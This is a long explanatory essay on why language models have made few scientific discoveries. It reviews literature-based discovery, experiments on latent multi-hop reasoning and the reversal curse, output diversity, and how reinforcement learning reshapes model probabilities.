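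Few scientists have used these tools either. Smalheiser (2017), in *Rediscovering Don Swanson*, says that laboratory researchers have applied the A–B–C method successfully, but that scientists in general don't know the tools exist. *EpiphaNet*, which presents one such tool, says that information scientists liked Swanson's ideas but that the ideas had little influence on biomedical research. The field's modest record is partly due to this lack of use, so it doesn't prove that the literature contains few connections worth finding.

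Language models improve on the older software, which mostly counted terms, because they can use the meaning of a passage. *ResearchBench* (2025) tests whether they can find the knowledge needed for a new idea. The model gets the research question of a published paper and 75 other papers, including those that inspired the answer, and has to choose three. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, found about 46% of the true inspirations, compared with 4% for random choice. That is impressive, but 75 papers is a very small set, and it was chosen to include the right ones. The models also tended to choose papers close to the topic of the question, which is a weakness when the goal is to connect distant fields.

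*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stricter test. Six openly available models had to predict which drug targets (the molecules in the body that drugs act on) would enter a first clinical trial for a given disease in the following year. They ranked the real answers among ten times as many decoys. Depending on the model, a real answer ranked above a decoy 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But ranking targets by how often companies had already tried them against related diseases gave 75%.

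Siu and colleagues then gave the models evidence from a database of biomedical findings. Evidence dated before the decision barely helped. With the newest version of the database, one model reached 94%, but that version usually contained a record of the trial the model was supposed to predict. The same mistake could easily inflate the score of any system that is tested on past discoveries but can search current literature.

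This is poor evidence about the best models of 2026, because the six were fairly small and had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning. The test also measures something slightly different from discovery, because companies decide which targets enter trials, and a model would lose points for spotting a cure that everyone else had overlooked.

### The cost of checking every pair

If Patel's imagined person knew a million findings, they would have to check about 500 billion (5 × 10¹¹) pairs, because a set of *n* findings contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. At one minute per pair, without sleeping, this would take about 950,000 years, so it is unsurprising that people miss most of the connections among the things they know.

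A model could check every pair among a million findings for about $500 million, if each pair takes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1. A large company or a government could pay that. Doubling the number of findings roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and therefore the cost. MEDLINE already held over 16 million records when *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, a paper on automated literature searches, came out. Checking every pair with one finding from each record would cost about $128 billion. Checking every triple among just a million findings would cost about $167 trillion at the same rate, because there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples.

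Anyone searching this way would first discard the obviously pointless pairs. A lack of articles connecting two things is a very weak sign that a connection between them is promising. Swanson searched for 846 pairings of 47 diseases with 18 substances, nearly all chosen at random, and found no articles for 789 of them. Most of those pairs have no articles because there is no connection to find.

This makes judging the output much harder than producing it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 500 billion pairs contain a real discovery, and that the model recognizes 90% of these and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 500 million pairs, of which 900 would be real. An expert who spent an hour on each flagged pair would need about 250,000 working years. For even half of the flagged pairs to be real, the model could wrongly flag no more than about two in a billion of the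 pairs that contain no discovery.

*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sony AI system that combines a small language model with a network of 7.1 million published relationships among 254,806 biomedical entities, such as genes, drugs and diseases. These entities form about 32 billion pairs. The system predicts which undocumented relationships are real and gives each prediction a confidence score. For aging alone, 1.5 million predictions passed the confidence threshold. The team reviewed batches of them with biologists and tested three in the laboratory. The experiments confirmed two previously undocumented interactions, one between TP53 and BAMBI and the other between RAF1 and TNF.

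Two out of three is a good result, and closer to what Patel asked for than anything in the older literature on automated search. But biologists helped choose the three, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of the 1.5 million predictions are true. Testing them all at three per project would take half a million projects. No one has turned either of the two confirmed interactions into a treatment.

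### What remains of the puzzle

Patel's question loses the part that sounded most damning when models are compared with real people, who seldom notice cures even when they know the relevant facts well. He expected a person who had memorized the literature to notice them, but the man behind his own example made the connection by deliberately searching with a database. In 2023, people mostly used chatbots to answer the questions they had just asked, so a chatbot that never volunteered a cure was behaving much as a well-read doctor does.

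But the baseline doesn't excuse the models completely, because they had advantages that Swanson lacked. He was not a physician, and his method started from lists of titles. A model has processed much of both literatures and can work through pairs without getting tired. At $1 per million tokens, $10,000 would pay for 10 million pairs, enough to compare each of the 32,726 substance terms in Swanson's count with about 300 diseases. A search like that could plausibly turn up the occasional lead as good as magnesium, and it doesn't need to cover all of science to do so. Alexander and Kokotajlo both doubted that anyone had seriously tried, although Patel thought Google DeepMind had. (The essayist Gwern Branwen has since proposed that models run such a search continuously in the background.)

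The arithmetic suggests that deliberate searches produced so little in large part because candidates were judged poorly. Patel also pointed out that anyone who accepts the excuse and thinks models merely lack general intelligence should expect them, once they have it, to gain enormously from knowledge that no person could hold. Kokotajlo agreed and admitted that his forecast hardly took this into account.

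The comparison with people explains much less about the discoveries language models made in 2026. The first ones came overwhelmingly in mathematics, and some solved problems that people had tried and failed to solve for decades. If connections were rare only because any mind finds them hard to notice, the first discoveries should have been scattered across the sciences, wherever someone happened to run a search.

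## Combining two remembered facts inside the network

Models may also have a handicap that people lack. A model can learn one fact from a genetics paper and another from a paper on bleeding disorders, recall either when asked, and still be unable to use them together. On this explanation, models miss connections between fields because the network doesn't combine facts it learned from separate documents.

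Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A small model may have 32 layers and a larger one 80. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer updates using information stored in its weights and in the hidden states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

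For example, the gene F8 encodes factor VIII, a protein that helps blood clot, and a lack of factor VIII causes prolonged bleeding. Suppose someone asks for the main symptom of lacking the protein that F8 encodes, and the model has to answer in a single pass through its layers. The model needs two steps, or hops. The early layers have to turn the words "the protein that F8 encodes" into a representation of factor VIII, which researchers call the bridge entity because it links the two facts. Later layers have to retrieve what a lack of factor VIII does. If the model stores that second fact only in layer 10, and the representation of factor VIII doesn't form until layer 20, the model has both facts but can't combine them in that pass.

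A model that writes out its steps avoids this problem. Once it has written "factor VIII", those tokens enter at the first layer, so every layer is available again for the second hop. Researchers use the term latent multi-hop reasoning for combining the facts without writing out the steps.

### Where the second fact has to be

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these steps in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their queries was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt that made the model describe what each one represented. When a 40-layer Llama 2 model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17.

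They then examined queries that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 12 for these queries, compared with layer 9 for those it got right. This fits the idea that the first hop finished too late, but the gap was smaller in the other models and slightly reversed in two of them.

Their better evidence comes from what they called back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one, and let the model continue, which gave the model a second chance to use the earlier layers. This could correct 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model. That count is generous, because Biran and colleagues recorded a success if any pair of layers worked, and with so many pairs some successes could be luck. Still, the result suggests that the earlier layers often contained a fact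 that the later ones lacked.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) examines why training might not put the second fact where the model needs it. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to others. The training data contained every fact and many two-hop conclusions, but those conclusions were derived from only 95% of the facts.

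The model fit its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly, even when both facts came from the 95%. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered these almost perfectly, a kind of late generalization that researchers call grokking. It never improved on questions built from the other 5% of facts, even after 2 million steps.

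Wang and colleagues traced this to where the model stored facts. The lower layers handled the first hop. The upper layers held a second copy of a fact only if the training data had used that fact as a second hop, because training did not otherwise encourage storing one. Adding more facts or using a larger model did not help. A higher ratio of worked conclusions to single facts made the model generalize sooner, but only to facts that had already appeared in conclusions.

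If large models work the same way, this would make discovery harder. A new connection may well depend on a fact that nobody has yet used as a step towards anything else. Common facts appear in many chains of reasoning, so training favours storing them where later hops can use them, while an obscure laboratory finding may appear in only one paper.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two hops in a similar experiment. The model eventually made progress when only the first fact came from the excluded set, but kept failing when the second one did. They fixed this by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that a fact stored once was available for both hops. The altered model generalized to every type of two-hop question in the experiment. This supports the diagnosis, at least for small models in invented worlds.

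### Why layer order is not enough

If facts were stored in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, so a model should get about half of two-hop questions right. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found much worse results with invented facts. They trained existing models, including GPT-4o, on separate statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and answered well when they could write out the steps. Without written steps they did no better than chance, although the training data included direct answers to two-hop questions about 450 other couples.

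Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would store them in the right order. The model still did little better than chance. The researchers suspected that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output the name Hay, which may involve a different hidden state from the one it has when Hay is the subject of a question. If so, the model couldn't use the result of the first lookup to find the second fact.

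Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi taught them altered facts, for example that someone was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new fact at least 97% of the time, but with ordinary training they answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. At the point where the new country should have linked the two facts, the hidden state still mostly resembled the one for the old country.

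Shi replaced that hidden state with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name in a plain sentence. In one model, this raised accuracy from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Training the models to produce the right hidden state themselves worked even better, and they answered 62% to 71% of the questions, compared with 51% to 54% for facts from pretraining. This is a preprint that tested small models on only 213 questions, but directly replacing the suspected cause is a good way to test it.

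The hop-by-hop account may also be too simple for longer questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, they could detect the final answer around layer 4 on average, but the first bridge entity only around layer 6. A model working strictly hop by hop would have to find the bridge entity first. The researchers think early layers recall many associated items at once and later layers select one. They did not see this inversion on two-hop questions, so Biran and colleagues may still be right about those. Recall by association is also a poor model for discovery, because it presumably depends on the question and answer having appeared near each other in earlier text.

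### Measuring the shortfall

The question about F8 would be a poor test of whether a model combines two facts. Many documents link F8 directly to hemophilia, so a model could name the symptom without representing factor VIII. Biran and colleagues removed this kind of shortcut by discarding queries that a model could still answer with part of the question missing. For example, if a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, a correct answer to the full query is little evidence that it combined two facts.

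Suppose instead that no document mentions a certain gene together with a certain symptom. A model recalls which protein the gene encodes 90% of the time, and which symptom a lack of that protein causes 90% of the time. If the two recalls are independent, it recalls both facts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If it answers the combined question correctly only 50% of the time, the 31-point gap comes from failing to combine the facts. The independence assumption hardly matters, because the model recalls both facts between 80% and 90% of the time however much the lapses overlap.

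Balesni and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which only the first fact was invented, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and the second was a real fact about that language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so by the same arithmetic it should have answered about 64% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered only about 20%. This was still well above chance, and the model couldn't have used a shortcut because the people didn't exist, so models can compose facts internally to some extent.

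Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested larger models without written reasoning on questions that chain real but unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4, the leading model when Patel first asked his question, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-hop questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

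Greenblatt's scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were helped by meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which he added after each question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score fell to 46%. The filler gives a model more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so the improvement is another sign that running out of layers isn't the whole problem. Gemini's score is also less certain than the others, because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning and had to count any response that contained some as wrong. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the result.

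Models had clearly improved at combining facts without written reasoning, though. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that they would still struggle to do this by 2026. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts.

In *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues turned off reasoning in DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models and asked questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They kept only questions for which a model could answer each single-fact step separately. The models still got only 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions right, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

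| Test | Rate at which both facts should be available | Correct answers without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues: two invented facts | Nearly 100% | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues: one invented fact, one real | About 64% | About 20% |
| Shi: one altered fact, one from pretraining | 83% to 91% | 30% |
| Greenblatt: real facts, Opus 4.5 | About 99% | Under 31% |
| Detkov and colleagues: real facts, three open models | 100% | 37% to 64% |

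When Detkov and colleagues put the same kinds of facts in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models got every two-hop question right. The models could therefore combine facts, but had trouble doing so from memory. Balesni and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3 could combine invented facts from its training to some extent if both had appeared in the same training document. So models most easily combine facts that a person has already put side by side, but a cure that nobody has noticed is likely to depend on facts that nobody has yet put together.

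Smaller models struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that required following one of these links. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Models seem to need a lot of pretraining to learn even the simplest composition.

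### Facts that models learn in one direction

Order also matters within a single fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that the training documents contained statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When prompted with the description, the trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

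In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that this problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because documents mention a few things constantly and most things rarely. A model will see a famous fact stated in both directions but may see a rare one stated in only one direction. They reduced the problem by also training on reversed text, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. The training objective also matters. GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023).

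This could easily make a model miss a cure, because someone looking for a treatment starts from the disease, while a paper on fish oil starts from fish oil. A model that learned "fish oil makes blood less viscous" may not recall fish oil when asked what makes blood less viscous. Writing out the reasoning doesn't directly help, since the model can't write down a fact it fails to recall. But it could list a few hundred common substances and write down what each one does to blood, so that it recalls each fact in the direction it learned it.

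### Patterns across many documents

Some evidence points the other way. Suppose many documents each give the distance between an unnamed city and a different known city. The unnamed city can be identified only by combining the documents. If a model trained on them can name the city without seeing them again or writing out any reasoning, it has done what researchers call inductive out-of-context reasoning.

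*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability with five tasks from different domains. After further training on documents that only implied a fact, models could state it directly and use it in other tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The training worked even in cases where the models failed to infer the fact from the same kind of examples in a prompt. In the two-hop tests, by contrast, models used facts far more easily when they were in the prompt.

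The two sets of results are compatible. In the city example, every document gives evidence about the same unknown, so training can adjust the weights towards one answer that makes all the distances easier to predict. A link between a gene and a symptom may depend on only two sentences in the training set, and a model can predict both well without connecting them. Models are therefore more likely to absorb a pattern that runs through thousands of papers than a connection between two particular findings. Demski was right to suspect that models infer things that no single document states, but this ability may not extend to finding the kind of cure Patel had in mind.

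### What written reasoning leaves unexplained

Chain of thought removes most of the composition failure. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's multi-hop questions right, close to what its recall of single facts would predict. But the discoveries of 2026 came mostly in mathematics. If composition had been the main obstacle to discovery, discoveries should have spread across the sciences once models routinely wrote long chains of thought, and biology should have benefited at least as much as mathematics because it has so many separately reported facts to combine.

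Skill at latent composition doesn't track general progress very well either. Opus 4 did better than its successor Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's test.

This failure helps explain why a model doesn't finish pretraining with a collection of new connections. A scientist who reads about blood viscosity can stop and think about where else it came up. Wang and colleagues point out that models have no written reasoning to help them during pretraining. Any connections they form at that stage have to form inside the network, where models are weakest at combining facts.

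Difficulty combining facts inside the network doesn't explain why a model that can write out its reasoning still misses a connection. Two-hop tests can't settle this, because each question specifies which facts to look up. For example, "the symptom of lacking the protein that F8 encodes" directs the model to a protein and then to a symptom. A person looking for a new treatment isn't told which facts to look up, which is also why open discovery is harder than closed discovery in Swanson's A–B–C method. A model thinking about a disease could write pages about the topics that usually appear with it without mentioning the one relevant fact from another field.

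There is some evidence that models have this problem. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro a reasoning task with many possible routes to the answer. Both models failed badly under every style of prompting, and looking up the relevant facts for them didn't help. A small transformer that kept training on the facts long after memorizing them was almost perfect. However, both large models came out before developers used RL to train long chains of thought. In ResearchBench, where models had to choose the papers that had inspired a new idea, they tended to pick papers close to the topic of the question. They were given the more distant papers too, so failing to recall them can't have been the reason.

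The unit distance proof is evidence on the other side, because the model applied algebraic number theory to a geometry problem that most people had approached with other tools. But it had a lot of room to reason and was given a precise question, so it didn't have to come up with one itself. We don't know how often models make such connections when they try.

A scaffold could also bring up some facts a model would otherwise miss, by prompting it for 100 biological features of a disease and then for 100 facts about each feature, including facts from unrelated fields. Checking the resulting 10,000 combinations would cost only $10 at the price assumed earlier for pairs of findings. The model would still miss any fact it couldn't recall from these prompts.

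## What training rewards and what it makes rare

A scaffold has to prompt for a fact from another field because the model is unlikely to include it unprompted. Training determines what a model is likely to write, so perhaps models made no discoveries because nobody had trained them to.

Pretraining lowers a loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Over many texts, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If 70% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with the same word, the model minimizes its loss by giving that word a probability of 70%, whether or not the texts are correct.

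Suppose a million people each write a sentence about what might help with Raynaud's syndrome, and only one of them writes "fish oil". A model that gave fish oil a probability of 1% would predict that one writer much better than a model that gave it one in a million. But it would have to take the extra probability away from what the other 999,999 people wrote. Averaged over everyone, the loss would rise by about 0.01 because of the majority and fall by about 0.000009 because of the one writer. The rise is roughly a thousand times the fall, so training would lower the probability of fish oil again, even if fish oil worked.

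This doesn't make discoveries impossible. The training text includes papers that announced discoveries, and a model that could work out a paper's result before the paper stated it would have a lower loss on that paper. But such papers are a tiny part of the text, which is close to Amodei's worry that the most important words are rare. The probabilities also depend on context, so the same model might give fish oil quite a high probability after a page about blood viscosity.

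### Kokotajlo's rule and Wolf's yes-men

In his 2025 conversation with Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a rule of thumb for explaining failures like this one by asking what the developers trained the AI to do. He thought pretraining did little to reward models for connecting facts. Patel objected that discoveries are so valuable that companies would surely want to train for them. Kokotajlo answered that building an RL environment (a set of tasks with a way to score them) for new scientific discoveries would be "really gnarly". An answer key can't contain an unknown result, and scoring a proposed drug could take months in a laboratory. Patel replied that this difficulty might be a reason to expect slower progress.

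The rule is a bit too easy to apply after the fact. Models can write sonnets in the style of Cormac McCarthy, though nobody trained them specifically to do so. The rule is more useful as a prediction that discoveries should come first in fields where developers can build the training environment, which in April 2025 meant mathematics and programming.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had made a harsher criticism the month before. Amodei had written that AI could compress a century of science into five to ten years. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been a straight-A student who could guess the exam questions, but as a PhD student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, because he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thought developers were building the same kind of model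 by training it to be a compliant helper and testing it on questions with known answers. Such a model fills gaps between things people already know, but it doesn't propose ideas that contradict nearly every text it learned from, the way Copernicus did. Wolf later told Fortune (2025) that in most big discoveries people want the most interesting output, not the most likely one.

The unit distance counterexample is evidence against part of this. Most experts believed Erdős, so a yes-man would have kept trying to prove him right. The result also contradicts Wolf's claim that models had generated no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, since it used algebraic number theory to settle a question in geometry. But readers of a published conjecture already know it might be false, so the model didn't have to think of doubting it by itself. In the same essay, Wolf correctly expected models to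 produce impressive proofs. He predicted that one would soon write a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this wouldn't count as a paradigm shift. The part of his argument that still holds is mainly about new questions and concepts, which is a higher standard than the one Patel started with.

### Toy tests of originality

Kokotajlo and Wolf argued from general principles. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether next-token training itself makes models less original. Its example of a creative leap is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question, even though the word comes last.

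Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into a task called sibling discovery. An invented network has "parents", each linked to a set of "children". The model trains on strings that name two children of the same parent and then the parent, and it must produce new ones. Another task is to find three points that are all linked to each other. Two more ask for lists of links that form a circle or a line when put in the right order. The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that followed the rules, did not repeat one another and had not appeared in training.

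Next-token training encourages a shortcut in the sibling task, where the model writes two children and then their parent. The parent is easy to predict once both children are given, so the model has little reason to learn to choose the parent first. Instead, it tries to learn which child follows which. With 100 parents that have 50 children each, that means learning about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings rather than 5,000 links between parents and children. This takes far more data, and in practice the model mostly repeats strings from its training.

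The researchers compared next-token training with multi-token training, in which the model has to predict the whole string at once and can't look at the earlier tokens of the right answer. Multi-token training raised the score of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. Diffusion models, which start from a fully masked string and fill it in over several steps, also beat next-token models of similar size, by up to five times. The researchers had picked a learning rate that favored next-token training, so the comparison was fair to it. But small transformers gained much less from multi-token training, and sometimes nothing.

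Nagarajan and colleagues also changed where the randomness comes from. Normally, the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. The researchers instead put a meaningless string of random characters before each training example and gave the model new random strings during testing. The outputs were varied and original even when the software always picked the most likely token. In the larger model, random sampling without these strings produced almost nothing original. The researchers suggest that a random start lets the model settle on one idea early instead of keeping many half-formed ideas open at every token, but they say they don't fully understand why it works.

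The results on these tasks don't show that next-token training is to blame for the missing discoveries. The networks were tiny, the models only had to produce more examples of a pattern they had already seen, and the researchers expected the gap to shrink with more data. They also didn't test RL or chain of thought. A model that can write notes before it answers could write down "sneakers" first, which would remove the difficulty in the sibling task. Writing notes would help less with triangles, which have no natural starting point. Nagarajan and colleagues doubted that writing out ideas could replace planning in general, because a model might have to list every candidate by trial and error.

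### How similar the answers are

Real models seem to repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

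However, these scores are weaker evidence of sameness than they appear. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would have been.

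The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found that answers fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models and collected 750 answers, of which 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, including a glacier and a calligrapher. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. Of the 37 comparisons they collected, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

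Models often contain unusual ideas, but a person who asks once will probably get a common one. Asking models from several companies helps less than it should, because they tend to give the same answer. For open questions in science, the most common suggestion is usually one that researchers have already tried.

If models are more uniform than people, next-token training alone doesn't explain why. A model that perfectly matched the frequencies in human writing would produce metaphors as varied as those in the writing. Any extra uniformity probably comes from later training, or from companies training on each other's outputs, which Jiang and colleagues mention as one possible cause.

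### How reinforcement learning changes the odds

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards results directly, so it can favor an idea that few people would write. To keep the model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs and is zero when the model hasn't changed.

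*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the log of an output's new probability equals the log of its old probability, plus its reward divided by β, plus a constant. Therefore

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose an idea has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and earns a reward of 1, while every other idea earns 0. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the idea's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 leaves the idea at about 2%. On average, it would appear about once in 50 sampled answers, compared with once in a million before training.

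| Old probability of the idea | β | Other rewarded answers | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | None | 2.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | None | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | A standard answer with an old probability of 1% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | None | 0.000002% |
| 0 | Any | Any | 0 |

The third row matters most for originality. If a standard method also passes the check, it ends up with almost all of the probability, because it earns the same reward as the original method and started out far more likely. An original method gains much more when the standard ones fail. They often fail on open problems, since otherwise someone would probably have solved those problems already. But training problems generally have known answers, and standard methods are good enough for many of them.

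The formula also describes the result of ideal training, which real training may not reach. A model can only be rewarded for an answer it produces. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a model with a trillion parameters, which wrote 16 answers each time it was given a question. At that rate, an idea with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would appear about once in 62,500 visits to the same question, so most original ideas this unlikely would never be rewarded.

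*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can drive a model towards repeating just a few correct answers if it can't represent the ideal mixture of them. A larger β keeps more variety but may prevent the model from learning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a strong penalty worked well for a small model on one task, but on another, MathIR, the model found a correct answer within eight tries only 20.7% of the time. Replacing the penalty with rehearsal of different correct solutions the model had found earlier raised this to 81.6%.

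### Whether RL adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or just makes it use old ones more reliably. They usually measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its pass@1 has risen from 10.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from about 96% to 50%, because the original model would nearly always solve both problems in 256 attempts and the trained model can solve only the easier one.

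*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models (the same models before RL) overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In a separate experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Adding a weak KL penalty didn't help, and greatly reduced the share solved within 128 attempts.

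To check whether the base models were reaching correct answers by chance, Yue and colleagues read their reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one correct chain of thought for most of them. In a test on only two problems, they also found that the base model already assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. By contrast, training a model on reasoning written by a stronger model raised its success rate however many attempts it was allowed. They concluded that RL as then practised kept models within the limits of their base models.

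The main reply was a 2025 paper on prolonged RL, called ProRL. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL claims that longer training can solve some problems that the base model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that the gains came on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model was weak. It also reports that RL in stages took a model to a 100% success rate on an invented family of problems that required new strategies. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images failed every maze with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts. After RL, it succeeded on about 10% of mazes with two turns.

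Results from 2026 are mixed on whether RL expands the set of problems a model can solve or only sharpens the model, making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL improved a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but only sharpened the model if it had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, possibly because it had less left to discover.

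*Ring-Zero* reports that in early RL training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite order, in which the range of solvable problems shrinks first and may expand with prolonged training. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that RL sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behavior on problems at the edge of its ability.

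Part of this disagreement is about what to call a new ability. If RL raises an idea's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 2%, the chance of seeing it in 1,024 attempts goes from about 0.1% to nearly 100%. Anyone measuring pass@1024 would report a new ability, because a thousand attempts are too few to distinguish a one-in-a-million idea from an impossible one. By the formula, however, RL only reweighted something the base model could already have written.

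Sharpening can also matter much more in a long argument than in a short one. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps in a row and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete the proof about twice in ten billion attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. In a real proof the model can do better than this, because it can notice a mistake and go back. Still, training on problems with known answers could make each step more reliable, and the model could then finish proofs that it would almost never have completed before.

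*Ring-Zero* argues that RL can't supply a proof technique that was missing from the pretraining text, so pretraining sets a rigid upper bound. Its experiments don't directly test this claim. Even if the claim is true, the bound would still allow many discoveries like the unit distance proof, which, according to Gowers, drew on many published ideas.

### The mathematical results as a test

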